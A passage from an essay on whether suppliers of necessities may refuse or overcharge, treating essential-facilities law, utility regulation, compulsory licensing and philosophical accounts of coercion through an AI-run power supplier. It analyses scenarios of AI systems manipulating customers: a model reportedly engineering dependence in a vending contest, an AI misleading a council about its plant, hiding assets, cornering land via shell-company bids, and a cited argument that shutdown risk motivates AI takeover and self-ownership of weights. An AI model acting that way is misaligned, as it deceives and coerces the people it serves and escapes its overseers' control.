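Legal scholars and economists disagree about whether AI models should be subject to a duty like this. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve customers more cheaply than several could, because training is very expensive and each extra customer adds little cost. They want competition authorities to stop a leading developer from extending its power into the businesses that use its model, and regulators to set standards that include reliability and non-discrimination. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) go further and would apply utility law's tools to the whole supply chain, including rules that require chip and cloud companies to serve customers on equal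 terms.

Sceptics argue that technology changes too fast for anything to stay essential. Judge Douglas Ginsburg and his co-authors, quoted by Wong-Ervin and colleagues, say that supporters of forced sharing have often underestimated a determined rival's ability "to compete around the facility". They add that data is easier to work around than a physical structure.

So far, the sceptics are closer to the truth about models. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a maker of coding software, with less than a week's notice. Anthropic's rival OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and one of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf's customers suffered some disruption, but they could use Google's models or buy access to Claude themselves. Windsurf would have found it very hard to prove that Claude was essential under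 the *MCI* test. The same would be true of most business uses today, because open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

Narechania and Sitaraman's proposal is more persuasive for chips and data centres. TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and a rival can't overcome a shortage with a few months of clever engineering. The best models could also become essential if their lead over rivals widened, or in cybersecurity, where a few months can decide whether a defence works. But developers and governments withhold models in that field because they think sharing is dangerous, and even the Android Auto judgment allows a refusal on security grounds. A court would then have to judge whether the danger was real, largely on evidence from the company that benefits from the refusal.

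### Innkeepers, grain elevators and power companies

A much older set of duties protects customers, whether or not they compete with the supplier. English judges required innkeepers, ferrymen and carriers to take anyone who would pay a reasonable price, if there was room. In *Lane v. Cotton* (1701), Chief Justice Holt gave the example of a traveller whose horse loses a shoe. If the blacksmith refuses to replace it, the traveller can sue, because the blacksmith has offered his trade to the public. Holt dissented in the case, but his account of these duties became a standard one.

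*Munn v. Illinois* (1877) applied the idea to modern business. Grain from the Midwest passed through Chicago, where nine firms controlled fourteen large grain elevators and agreed on prices each year. Illinois set a maximum charge for storage. Munn and Scott, who ran one of the elevators, charged more and operated without the required licence, and the state fined them $100.

They argued that the law took their property without due process. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two, holding that owners who devote property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of that use. Justice Field objected in dissent that this would put almost any business at the mercy of a legislature. In 1934 the Court largely accepted that legislatures had such broad power, but it rejected his objection and allowed New York to regulate the price of milk.

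In *Munn*, the Court said owners could escape control by giving up the business, which leaves a gap when a supplier threatens to stop. Later utility laws closed much of this gap. In the United States, for example, an interstate gas pipeline needs a federal regulator's permission to abandon a service, and electricity companies usually need similar permission from their state.

Governments can also order companies to supply in an emergency. In December 2000, with California close to blackouts, the US energy secretary ordered generators and traders to sell electricity to the state's grid operator. Many had been holding back because they doubted that the utilities could pay. The order kept power flowing, and the parties then spent years arguing about the price.

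A regulated utility normally has to serve everyone in its area without unfair discrimination, at a price the regulator approves. In the traditional method, the company's yearly revenue is

operating costs + depreciation + (allowed rate of return × investment not yet recovered)

If the town's supplier has $40 million a year in operating costs and depreciation, $100 million of unrecovered investment and an allowed return of 8 percent, the regulated price is $40 million + $8 million = $48 million a year. Closing the old plant raised the bargained price, but it wouldn't raise the regulated price because the formula doesn't include the town's fallback.

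The weakness is that the regulator has to know the supplier's costs. If the supplier reported costs of $55 million instead of $40 million, the price would rise to $63 million. An AI operator might know far more about its costs than any regulator. The regulator would probably need its own AI to check the figures, preferably from another developer.

### Licences to copy a medicine

A compulsory licence lets others make a patented medicine in return for a payment, but doesn't require the patent owner to supply anything. World Trade Organization rules allow countries to issue these licences on grounds they choose. The applicant usually has to try to negotiate with the patent owner first, but a government can waive that step in an emergency.

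In 2007 Brazil was paying Merck $1.59 a pill for the HIV drug efavirenz. Merck offered a 30 percent discount, to about $1.11, but Brazil issued a compulsory licence and bought a generic version from India for about 45 cents. In 2012 India licensed a local company, Natco, to copy Bayer's cancer drug Nexavar, which cut the price of a month's treatment from about 280,000 rupees to 8,800. The licence required Natco to pay Bayer 6 percent of sales.

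A compulsory licence gives the buyer a better fallback in bargaining, so a government may gain just by threatening to issue one. Brazil had won several discounts from drug companies this way before 2007. The threat works only if someone else can make the drug. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its patents on Covid-19 vaccines during the pandemic, but it didn't share its manufacturing methods. Afrigen, a South African company, took until early 2022 to make a laboratory batch of its own version, which was still far from a product that people could use.

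An AI model is easier to copy than a vaccine in one respect, because a perfect copy of the file will run on any suitable computers. A compulsory licence for a grid operator's software would have to cover the trained model and the plant's records, since a licence for the patents alone would be nearly useless. Such a licence would help much less if the AI had goals of its own, for the same reason that buying a copy would.

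### What the town could do

Under American competition law, the town would have its strongest case, following *Otter Tail*, if it tried to run the electricity service itself or bring in another supplier and the AI-run company blocked access to the power lines. The town would then be a competitor or a competitor's ally. It would have almost no case if it only wanted the same electricity at last year's price.

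European law protects buyers more, because it also prohibits unfair prices. The drug company Aspen bought a group of old cancer medicines whose patents had expired, raised their prices by several hundred percent in some countries, and threatened to withdraw them when governments resisted. In 2021 it promised the European Commission to cut its prices by an average of about 73 percent and to guarantee supply for five years. For the five years after that, it must either keep supplying the drugs or let another company take over its marketing approvals. The town needs something close to this. But authorities bring few such cases, because they have to show that a price is excessive and not just high.

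Any of these claims needs a defendant. If a firm owns the AI, the town sues the firm. If an AI operator caused the trouble against its owner's wishes, the town can still sue the owner, though an order is useless if the owner can't make the AI obey. An AI pursuing its own goals is not a legal person anywhere, so the town would have nobody to sue unless a person or company held the AI's assets. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law might let software control a company that has no human members. If so, the town could sue that company, but the AI might move anything valuable out of it before judgment. States that control a necessity are even harder to sue, because foreign courts generally can't order a government to sell.

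A court also needs a way to punish a defendant that disobeys. The Commission can fine Meta up to 10 percent of its yearly turnover, plus up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Fines work on Meta because it wants money and has a business in Europe that it can't move. They would have little effect on an AI that didn't care about money or whose computers were beyond the court's reach. Jailing human directors for contempt of court sometimes works when they refuse to comply, but there is no obvious equivalent for an AI.

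An order to supply can also come too late, even if the defendant obeys it. The Commission issued its order almost eight months after Meta's ban, which was fast for a competition case. Italy and Brazil were quicker but still needed weeks. A hospital that lost its power supply would need an order sooner, because its backup generators typically have only enough stored fuel for a few days.

Utility regulation would fill several of these gaps because its duties apply before any dispute begins:

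| The town's problem | Under essential-facilities law | Under utility regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The price jumps at renewal | Usually lawful in the United States | The regulator approves the price |
| The supplier threatens to stop | The town has to prove harm to competition | The supplier needs permission to stop |
| Reserves are low just before renewal | No duty to hold any | The licence can require minimum reserves |
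| Only the supplier's AI can run the plant | A court might order access for a rival, but not a trained crew | The licence can require records, manual controls and practice runs |
| The supplier ignores the order | Fines and court orders | Fines, loss of the licence and a replacement operator |

Britain has used the last of these remedies. When the energy company Bulb failed in November 2021, a court appointed administrators to keep supplying its roughly 1.6 million customers, using government money to buy the gas and electricity. No household lost power. Bulb was bankrupt but had not refused to supply, and its staff and systems kept working. The same arrangement for an AI-run supplier would need people or another AI ready to take over the grid. The regulator would have to make this a condition of the original licence, while the supplier still wanted the town's business.

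Regulation can also come too late. When the town signs, a new supplier with a cheap offer and a working competitor next door doesn't look like a monopolist, and the town might not think to regulate it until the old plant has gone. Most places already regulate electricity lines, but many leave the price of generation to the market, and no country yet treats AI models or rented computing power as a utility. A legislature could attach the duties to the service instead of to the supplier's market share, so that anyone who runs a town's grid would have to accept them from the first day, as a ferryman did whether or not another boat was available.

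## Is refusing to sell a necessity a form of coercion?

American competition law would probably let the town's supplier charge $88 million a year. Whether the supplier would be coercing the town is a separate question. It matters most to people who want the state to leave trade alone, because nearly all of them make an exception for coercion. They want the police to stop a mugger, even though the victim in some sense agrees to hand over the wallet. If a threat to cut off electricity is similar, they have a reason to want the state to interfere with the supplier too.

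Friedrich Hayek, Murray Rothbard and Robert Nozick all defended private property and free markets, but they disagreed about someone who owns the only water in a desert. Hayek thought the owner could coerce people by withholding the water. Rothbard thought withholding it could not be coercion, and Nozick thought the owner didn't fully own it.

### The spring in the oasis

Hayek, in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), defines coercion as making someone act for another person's purposes instead of their own. The victim still chooses, but the coercer has arranged the alternatives so that obeying is the least painful one. Coercion requires both a threat of harm and an intention to bring about particular conduct. Hayek objects to coercion mainly because it stops people from using what they know to pursue their own plans.

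A high price isn't normally coercive, even if the seller has a monopoly. If a famous artist will paint your portrait only for an enormous fee, you can do without the portrait. Hayek says the seller's terms can't be coercive unless the service is "crucial to my existence or the preservation of what I most value".

His example of a monopolist who does coerce is the owner of a spring in an oasis. People settle there assuming they will always be able to get water at a reasonable price. A second spring then dries up, and they have to do whatever the owner of the remaining one demands.

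By this standard, the supplier isn't coercing the town as long as emergency power is available at $90 million. The terms are harsh, but the town can refuse them and keep the hospital running. Without the emergency supply, the town would be in the same position as the settlers.

Hayek's view of intentions is harder to follow. He says that a starving man who takes a miserable job from the only person willing to employ him is not coerced, as long as nobody created his predicament to make him serve their ends. The owner of the spring didn't dry up the other one either, but Hayek makes an exception for essential services. He doesn't fully explain why that exception excludes a job that keeps someone from starving.

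A supplier that persuaded the town to close its own plant, planning to raise the price afterwards, would be a clearer case of coercion than the oasis, because it would have created the dependence on purpose. Mythos Preview's conduct in the vending-machine contest followed this pattern, although its rival could have bought snacks elsewhere.

Hayek's remedy is to make the monopolist charge every customer the same price. This rule would stop an owner from singling out one settler for special demands, but it lowers the price only if enough customers can leave. Suppose a supplier serves fifty towns like the one in the example. At just under $60 million, it keeps all fifty and earns about $20 million from each, or $1 billion in total. At just under $90 million, it keeps only the towns that have closed their plants but earns about $50 million from each, so the higher price is more profitable once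 more than twenty towns have closed theirs. In the oasis, where everyone depends on the spring, the rule wouldn't lower the price.

Hayek argued that people can be free with almost no property of their own, provided no single owner controls everything they need. He thought having many owners to choose from protects people most, so equal prices are a weak substitute for that choice.

### What is a reasonable price?

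In *Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, a 1961 critique reprinted in 1981, Ronald Hamowy asked at what price the sale of water becomes coercive, whether one dollar a gallon, ten, or a thousand. A "reasonable" price can't mean the competitive price, because there is no competition to set one. He also asked whether it would be coercive if the owner wanted only the settlers' friendship in return.

This objection is stronger for a spring than for a power station. A regulator that knows the supplier's costs can calculate a price, as in the $48 million example, even if people disagree about the right rate of return. A price can also be unreasonable even if no one knows exactly where unreasonable prices begin. As for friendship, a demand for something other than money may fit Hayek's definition better than a high price does. A town that had to support its supplier politically to get electricity would have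 less control over its own plans than one that only paid too much.

Hamowy also asked which goods count as indispensable. Hayek says a hostess who insists on formal dress isn't coercing her guests. But suppose a guest values his social standing above everything, and his dinner jacket is at the cleaners. The hostess is then threatening what he most values. If she also makes him wash all the silver and china, she seems to be coercing him by Hayek's definition.

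Hayek could avoid this problem by dropping "what I most value" and keeping only survival and health. His book already says that coercion should be judged by its effect on a normal, average person. *Hayek's Conception of Freedom, Coercion, and the Rule of Law*, a 1980 article in Reason Papers, objects that some authority then has to decide who is normal. That is true, but authorities make such decisions whenever they list essential services for strike law, and electricity and water are easy cases.

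Hamowy's hardest case is an owner who considers the spring sacred and won't sell at any price. The settlers die of thirst, but the owner hasn't coerced them, because he wants nothing from them. Under Hayek's definition, the owner who sells at a terrible price coerces the settlers and the one who lets them all die does not. This seems odd, but a murderer who makes no demands doesn't coerce his victim either, and coercion isn't the only serious wrong. An AI that kept all its computing power for its own work would resemble the owner of the sacred spring. People could have a very strong complaint against it even though it hadn't coerced them.

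### Worse off than what?

Hayek's reply, *Freedom and Coercion*, also reprinted in 1981, added the condition that the coercer's action must leave the other person worse off than they would have been without it. Under this condition, an offer that only adds to someone's options can't be coercive, however high the price.

This deals with the artist, but it also seems to clear the owner of the spring, whose offer to sell gives the settlers an option they wouldn't otherwise have. Hayek admitted that the distinction was difficult to state, and answered that some services are "rights to be counted upon". For example, he thought the only doctor available to perform an urgent operation should have a legal duty to operate even if the patient can't pay, and should receive a normal fee if the patient can. Because people are entitled to rely on such help, refusing it except on unusual terms makes their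 position worse.

So Hayek measures the settlers' loss against what they have a right to expect, not against the disagreement point or the no-interaction baseline, the comparisons used for the town. But he warned in his book against defining coercion in terms of rights or legitimate expectations, because societies create those rights to prevent coercion. His reply therefore needs a separate account of who is entitled to what, and he provides only a few examples.

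Hamowy answered that even the dinner guest meets the new condition. The invitation gives him another option, but because his jacket is at the cleaners, he is more miserable than he was before the hostess decided to have a party. Hayek could reply that nobody has a right to a world without parties, which is a good answer but again depends on rights.

The Reason Papers article makes the related objection that the owner owes the settlers nothing, because they only assumed they would have cheap water and nobody had promised it to them. It also describes three owners who, without colluding, all charge more than the settlers can pay, with the lowest price at $50,000 a cup. If one owner coerces the settlers, why don't three? Hayek might reply that none of the three has enough control to run the settlers' lives, so the settlers are too poor to buy water but aren't under anyone's command. That reply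 would fail if one AI set all three prices.

### Rothbard's physician

For Rothbard, coercion means physical violence, or the threat of it, against someone's person or justly held property. Mises Daily's *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion* reprints the chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* in which he argues that the freedom to make an exchange includes the freedom not to make it. In his view, the owner of the spring may charge whatever people will pay, or refuse to sell at all, because he didn't poison the other springs and isn't responsible for the desert.

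Rothbard then imagines an epidemic in a community with one physician. The physician may charge a very high fee, or leave town and let people die. Others may condemn him morally, but Rothbard thinks that calling his refusal coercion implies that his patients may force him to work, which would be slavery.

Rothbard presents a dilemma for anyone who accepts free markets but wants the state to restrain "economic power". Suppose A refuses to trade with B, and B pulls out a gun and orders A to trade. Either B is an aggressor whom the police should stop, or B is defending himself against A's coercion and the police should let him continue. Rothbard says there is "no middle ground" and that a critic must therefore treat either violence or refusal to exchange as the only kind of illegal coercion.

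The dilemma works for a single case, because the police have to take one side or the other, but they don't have to take the same side in every case. They could protect a settler who draws water to stay alive and still arrest a man who forces a shopkeeper to sell him a watch. Hamowy showed that the boundary between such cases is hard to draw, but that difficulty doesn't make it contradictory to treat them differently.

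Calling something coercive also doesn't commit anyone to using force against it. Hayek thought that a nagging spouse could be coercive, but that the state should stay out of it because interfering would require worse coercion. A town that believed its supplier was coercing it could build another plant instead.

The physician is also more sympathetic than the owner of a spring, because helping the patients would take his own labour. A rule that lets settlers draw water at a set price doesn't make the owner do any work. We can therefore reject forced labour and still limit what an owner may do with a natural resource, although enforcing that limit would require force or the threat of it.

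A deeper gap in Rothbard's argument is that defining coercion as violence doesn't settle the disputed question of whether the owner has a right to keep dying people away from the water. By his own definition, a settler who takes the water is an aggressor only if the owner justly holds that right.

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski raises another problem in *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026). If voluntary exchange is never coercive, coercion can't explain why a competitive market is better than a monopoly. Rothbard's followers could still prefer competition because it lowers prices, but they couldn't say that it makes customers freer.

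An AI that is only a tool clearly isn't like the physician, because ordering its owner to supply electricity might require the owner's staff to work but wouldn't enslave the software. An AI with its own goals is harder to classify. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems ownership of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing power they need to exist, with the same protection people have for their bodies. It argues that humanity's ability to turn an AI off gives the AI a reason to take over.

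If such an AI ran the town's grid, forcing it to keep working would look more like forcing the physician to work. The proposal wouldn't protect the AI's ownership of a power station, or of computers beyond those it needed to exist. A government could therefore take the turbines without violating the proposed rights, but this would do the town little good if nobody else could run them. The comparison with slavery also holds only if the AI can be wronged, which an argument about preventing a takeover doesn't show.

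### Nozick's water hole

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) starts with how the owner came to own the water. John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, held that people can acquire unowned things by working on them, provided they leave "enough and as good" for others. Nozick calls this condition the Lockean proviso.

A strict version of the proviso would make almost all ownership impossible. Suppose Y takes the last free plot of land and leaves Z with nothing to acquire. If that wrongs Z, Y's claim is invalid. But then X, who took the second-to-last plot, left Y with nothing Y could validly acquire, so X's claim fails too. The same reasoning invalidates every earlier claim, back to that of the first person who owned land.

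Nozick therefore uses a weaker version of Locke's proviso, under which owning a thing must not leave people who can no longer freely use it worse off. An owner who would leave them worse off can still meet the condition by compensating them. Neither losing the chance to become an owner nor losing business to a competitor counts as being made worse off.

The proviso continues to apply after the original acquisition. If nobody may take all the drinkable water in the world, nobody may buy it all either. If all the water holes in a desert dry up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes, even though the drought wasn't his fault. Nozick thinks the owner's property right never extended that far, not that other people's need overrides it.

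This avoids Rothbard's dilemma. A settler who draws water on fair terms isn't attacking the owner's property, because ownership of the water hole never included the power to keep him out. But Nozick doesn't say which terms are fair. He suggests only that the proviso might rule out "certain prices", and admits that this would be messy.

Nozick reaches the opposite conclusion about a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. Patients may die without the drug, but the researcher hasn't taken anything from them, since they can still get the same chemicals and the drug wouldn't exist without him. Nozick therefore thinks he is entitled to refuse, as is someone who buys his entire supply. Nozick's test is how an owner's acquisitions affect other people, not how badly they need what he has.

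Nozick also considers a case between those of the water-hole owner and the researcher, in which someone finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes all of it. At first nobody loses anything, because nobody else would have found it. As the years pass, it becomes more likely that someone else would have done so, and Nozick suggests that the finder's rights might shrink accordingly. Similarly, he argues that people who independently invent a patented thing should be free to use and sell it, and that a patent should last roughly as long as independent discovery would have taken.

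In a footnote, he adds that the owner of the last water hole would be in a different position if the owner's own precautions had saved it. Presumably this is because the water would have disappeared without the owner, which makes the owner more like the researcher.

All these judgments depend on a baseline, and Nozick admits that he hasn't fixed one. He thinks the baseline is very low compared with what people have in a society with private property, so an owner would violate the proviso only in a catastrophe. Spafford (2023) argues in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* that the proviso leaves nobody owning any natural resources, because taking them always leaves others worse off in a way the proviso forbids. Kinsella (2009) presents arguments in *Down with the Lockean Proviso* for abandoning it, including the objection that nobody can compare one person's satisfaction with another's. That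 objection seems weaker against Nozick's test, which compares each person's position under two arrangements. Deciding on compensation would still require some measure of the loss, though.

### An AI with a new medicine

An AI that designed a drug from ordinary chemicals would seem to have the same rights as Nozick's researcher. If the AI were a tool, those rights would belong to its owner. Either could refuse to sell, and patients would be no worse off than if the drug had never existed.

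But the right to exclude others might not last long. Suppose human chemists would have needed twelve years to find the drug, while a rival's AI would have found it in six months. By Nozick's rule of thumb, a patent should last six months, rather than the usual twenty years from filing. The faster AI makes discovery, the weaker any one discoverer's claim becomes. It would be hard to check how long rivals would have taken, because they may stop looking for a drug once they know it exists.

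The AI's materials may also be less common than the researcher's chemicals. Everyone else can still use the published papers an AI trains on, but no one else can use an advanced chip while the AI is using it. If a developer had bought most of the world's supply of these chips, other researchers might have failed to find the drug only because they couldn't get any. The patients could then argue that the developer had deprived them of a cure.

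A short patent might also discourage investment, as forced sharing can. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that a company will spend less on developing an autonomous AI if it won't benefit from what the AI discovers. But under Nozick's test, all that matters is whether an owner has left others worse off.

### Buying up land or energy

The result of Nozick's test is clearest when someone buys the entire supply of a natural resource that people need to survive. The result is the same whether the buyer is a person, a firm or an AI, and whether or not every seller agreed.

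Nozick thought one buyer would almost never acquire the whole supply of a necessity, because the price of what remains goes up as the buyer acquires more. The exception he imagined was a buyer who makes secret bids to all the owners at once, while each owner assumes that the others will still have some to sell. An AI could be good at making such bids. Suppose a region has 100 sites where someone could build a power station, and each owner would accept $1 million if the other sites seemed likely to stay available. If a buyer bought the sites one after another in public, the last few might cost $50 million each. An AI negotiating with all 100 owners on the same afternoon, through companies with different names, might get every site for a total of $100 million.

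The answer is less clear if the AI then treats people fairly well. Suppose it buys all the farmland in a country and grows more food than the previous owners did. It could charge high prices and still leave everyone better fed than they would be if nobody owned land. Because that baseline is so low, Nozick's proviso would protect people from starvation but let the AI keep nearly all the benefit of owning the land.

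### When success closes the alternatives

The hardest case is a supplier that becomes the only one because it is good at its job. The town's supplier reached that position without buying up anything, because it offered cheaper electricity and the town closed its own plant.

The supplier's rights might shrink anyway, since Nozick limits the water hole owner's rights even when the other holes dry up through no fault of his. But a power station is partly like the researcher's drug, because anyone can buy steel and turbines and build another. The supplier could also claim that, like the careful owner in Nozick's footnote, it kept its station going by running it well. That defence is weak here because the careful owner saved water that would otherwise have disappeared, whereas the town's old plant would probably still be running if the supplier had never arrived.

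The most the supplier could charge without leaving the town worse off depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | What the town would have | Highest price ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier stops selling today | Emergency supply | 90 |
| The supplier never existed | The old plant | 60 |
| Nobody could own power stations or their sites | Possibly no electricity at all | 100 |

Nozick seems to use different baselines in different places. His remarks about how low the baseline is fit the last row, which would allow a price even higher than the supplier could get by bargaining. But his researcher and his careful owner are in the right because of what would have happened without them, which fits the middle row. That row seems fairer for the town, because the supplier's arrival led the town to close its plant.

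Even then, the supplier has a strong reply. The proviso protects people who lose the use of something because someone else owns it, and nobody stopped the town from using its old plant. The town gave up the plant to save money and could build another in several years. The town's claim would be much stronger if the supplier had bought the only suitable site and refused to let anyone build there.

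## When do take-it-or-leave-it terms become coercive?

A supplier with every right to stop selling may still have no right to demand whatever it likes for continuing. Similarly, someone who learns of a politician's affair may usually reveal it or keep quiet, but commits blackmail by demanding money for silence. Contract law can follow the same reasoning, as *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard* (Lennox-King, 2007) explains. The demand attached to a threat can make it duress, meaning pressure that lets the victim escape a contract, even if the threatened act is lawful.

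So the town's supplier might be free to leave when its contract ends, but not free to ask for $88 million a year, or for control of the town's budget, in return for staying. Hayek, Rothbard and Nozick argued mainly about refusal. Three later philosophers are more helpful on the terms. Alan Wertheimer starts from what the seller owes the buyer, Serena Olsaretti from the buyer's reasons for agreeing, and Philip Pettit from the seller's power to change its mind.

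### What does the seller owe the buyer?

In *Coercion* (1987), Wertheimer argues that a proposal is coercive if the person making it threatens to leave the recipient worse off than they have a right to be, and the recipient has no reasonable alternative to accepting. A mugger's demand, for example, meets both conditions.

On this account, desperation alone doesn't make an agreement coerced, and the best argument for the account is that this is the right result. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that she will die unless he amputates her leg, and offers to operate for the usual fee. She has no more choice than the mugger's victim, but her consent is valid and she ought to pay, because the surgeon isn't threatening to wrong her.

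Whether the terms are coercive can therefore depend on the supplier's legal duties. If a licence obliges the supplier to serve the town at an approved price, "pay $88 million or we stop" is a threat to take away something the town has a right to, but if the contract has ended and the supplier owes the town no further service, the same demand is only a very bad offer. A promise could also create a duty to supply, and perhaps ordinary fairness could too.

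The main objection to this definition is that it leaves open what a supplier owes its customers. Rothbard could accept the definition and still conclude that the owner of the last spring coerces nobody, because he thinks the owner owes the settlers nothing. People who disagree about what a supplier owes its customers will also disagree about whether it is coercing them, so they can't settle their dispute by appealing to coercion.

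According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer also thought several baselines useful, depending on what is at issue. If the supplier had charged $50 million for ten years with no duty to continue, a demand for $88 million would be a threat compared with what the town had come to expect, but an offer compared with what the supplier owed it. The first comparison explains why the town feels threatened, but the second matters more for whether the town has to keep its side of the deal.

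### Choices with no acceptable alternative

Olsaretti holds that a choice is not voluntary if someone makes it because no alternative is acceptable by an objective standard of well-being, regardless of who or what removed the alternatives. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) recounts Olsaretti's example of Daisy, who wants to leave her desert city but stays because she would die on the journey. She is free to leave, since nobody is stopping her, but she doesn't stay voluntarily. Wendy lives in a city she likes, behind a fence she can't cross. She isn't free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because a lack of acceptable alternatives isn't why she stays.

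The case for this definition rests on responsibility. People normally have to bear the costs of their own choices, but it seems unfair to hold Daisy to a choice she made only because the alternative was death. Olsaretti makes voluntariness a necessary condition for this kind of responsibility in *The Concept of Voluntariness – A Reply*. She has used the idea against libertarian views of dangerous jobs. A worker who takes one because his family would otherwise go hungry hasn't voluntarily accepted the danger, even if the employer did nothing to make him poor.

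Her definition also covers a town that caused its own predicament. The council may have closed the old plant voluntarily, and voters can blame it for that, but its later agreement to the supplier's terms may still be involuntary.

The buyer's beliefs also matter. Colburn imagines a bank manager, Hilda, who opens the safe because she thinks a robber's gun is loaded. The gun is empty, so she could have refused, but she still acts involuntarily. Olsaretti accepts this. A supplier could exploit this by convincing a council that its old plant can never run again. An AI operator that kept the maintenance records would be well placed to do so.

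The obvious objection to Olsaretti is that her definition makes most choices to accept rescue involuntary. A drowning man grabs a rope because the alternative is death, whether the rescuer wants a fortune or nothing. But she can accept this without condemning the rescuer, because a choice can be involuntary without anyone having forced it. His lack of a voluntary choice only means that we should hesitate to hold the drowning man to whatever he promised for the rope.

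Colburn raises a harder problem about rescuers. A strong swimmer sees a baby drowning in a shallow pond and jumps in because every alternative is morally unacceptable. Olsaretti's definition seems to make the rescue involuntary and the swimmer not responsible for it. Colburn would therefore count an alternative as unacceptable only if it seriously harms the person choosing or someone whose well-being they treat as their own. Olsaretti finds this less convincing and thinks the moral character of the options should count too.

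Members of the town's council might have generators at home and lose nothing themselves if the hospital's power failed. On Colburn's narrower test, they would be signing voluntarily unless they treated the patients' welfare as their own. It would be odd to enforce the deal because they didn't, so Olsaretti's view is stronger, at least for people who bargain on behalf of others.

Another objection is that acceptability comes in degrees, while a choice is either voluntary or not. Econlib's *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable* argues that this defeats Olsaretti's attempt to judge markets by voluntariness. Emergency power at $90 million a year may be acceptable to the town, and at $900 million it clearly isn't, but no particular price in between marks the point where it becomes unacceptable. This is a real difficulty for a court that can only uphold or cancel a contract, though less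 so for one that can adjust the price.

### A supplier that could stop at any time

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that freedom is the absence of domination, not just of interference. One party dominates another when it can interfere in the other's choices at will. A slave with a kind master may go years without an order or a blow, but still has to stay on good terms with the master, who could become cruel at any time without anyone's permission.

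Pettit counts some refusals to sell as interference. His example is a pharmacist who refuses for no good reason to supply an urgently needed medicine, or who will sell it only on extortionate terms. A supplier that could do either at any moment would dominate its customers even if it never did.

Suppose the supplier charged the town a fair price for twenty years and never mentioned cutting off supply. The council might still hesitate to tax the supplier's land, inspect its reserves or give a rival permission to build. Neither Wertheimer's account nor a study of prices would reveal this hesitation, which is the best reason to take Pettit's account seriously.

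Pettit's account may demand too much, though. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that nobody could have the freedom it describes. The people need enough power to resist their government if they are to be safe from its domination, but with that much power they could also dominate any one of their members. Likewise, the town could end the supplier's domination by giving its council the right to seize the power station whenever the council disliked the price, but the council would then dominate the supplier.

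This objection is strongest against the idea of removing domination completely. A regulator that must follow published rules, and whose decisions either side can appeal, has less arbitrary power than the supplier or the council would have alone. Competition also helps. *Market Freedom as Antipower* argues that it restrains market power, and could in the limit eliminate it, because customers can leave a seller who mistreats them. For a necessity, this works only if other sellers can take over in time, which for the hospital means before its generators run out of fuel.

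### Rescue at sea

Judges have long had to deal with final offers made to people in desperate need, because a crew in trouble at sea can't look for better terms. Salvage law rewards volunteers who save ships or cargo from danger at sea. In *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903), a tug's master offered a choice between paying £1,000 and getting no rope. The court refused to enforce that price.

Lord Denning used the case as an example in the Court of Appeal's *Lloyds Bank Ltd v Bundy* (1974). He concluded from it and earlier cases that a court enforces a salvage agreement unless it is manifestly unfair and unjust, in which case the court decides what is fair.

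The reasoning is clearer in an earlier dispute over the steamship *Medina*, which struck a rock in the Red Sea in 1875 while carrying 550 pilgrims to Jeddah. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Cooper, 1996) describes passengers and crew crowded onto the rock, which stood six feet above the water. The weather was fine, but they could have drowned if it had changed. When the steamship *Timor* arrived, the *Medina*'s captain offered its captain £1,500 and then £2,000 to take everyone to Jeddah. The *Timor*'s captain wanted £4,000, the entire fare for the original voyage, and refused to let an arbitrator settle the amount. The *Medina*'s captain agreed to the £4,000, but his ship's owners later refused to pay.

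The judges sided with the owners. Lord Justice Brett reasoned that a captain who refused the terms would have been responsible for leaving 550 people in danger of drowning, and wrote, "That is compulsion to the mind of any honest man." His reasoning is much closer to Olsaretti's view than to Colburn's. The captain was in danger himself, but Brett's argument was about the captain's duty to the others.

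Compulsion alone doesn't invalidate a salvage agreement. Another judge, Sir Robert Phillimore, observed in 1876 that everyone who accepts salvage is in a sense compelled to, since they take a smaller loss to avoid a greater one. Philosophers later raised the same difficulty against Olsaretti. The courts responded by also requiring an exorbitant price before they would set an agreement aside, a rule Lennox-King traces to *The Rialto* (1891).

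Two American cases from 1891 show how much the alternatives matter. In *Spreckels v. The Jessomene*, a tug's captain threatened to leave a ship without help unless its master agreed to pay $12,000. The tug's side argued that the ship had been in extreme danger, presumably to justify the fee. The judge replied that, if so, the master had agreed under compulsion and the agreement wasn't binding. The court found no compulsion in *Blackburn v The Wellington*, where an officer from a second ship was present and competing for the job, and the disabled ship could easily have summoned tugs through a lighthouse.

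### Why rescuers still get paid

Courts replace extortionate rescue bargains at sea with a fair and often generous award, whereas simply cancelling the bargain could leave the rescuer with nothing. Swan (2009) explains in *The Restitutionary and Economic Analyses of Salvage Law* that courts want to encourage rescues, and that awards to professional rescuers have to cover the cost of keeping a vessel on standby.

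Suppose a tug costs £3,000 a year to keep ready and goes out to ten ships in that time, using £20 of coal on each trip. If it saves half of them and is paid only for those, it needs an average of £640 a rescue to break even. If shipowners paid only for the coal, the coast would soon have no tug. But the owner of a sinking ship worth £10,000 might promise almost that much for a tow. A fair award is well above £20 and well below £10,000.

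Swan quotes the American judge Joseph Story, who wrote that no decent legal system would let a rescuer "turn the price of safety into the price of ruin". High prices might bring more tugs to the coast, but they wouldn't necessarily make shipping much safer, and shipowners would lose time haggling while their ships sank.

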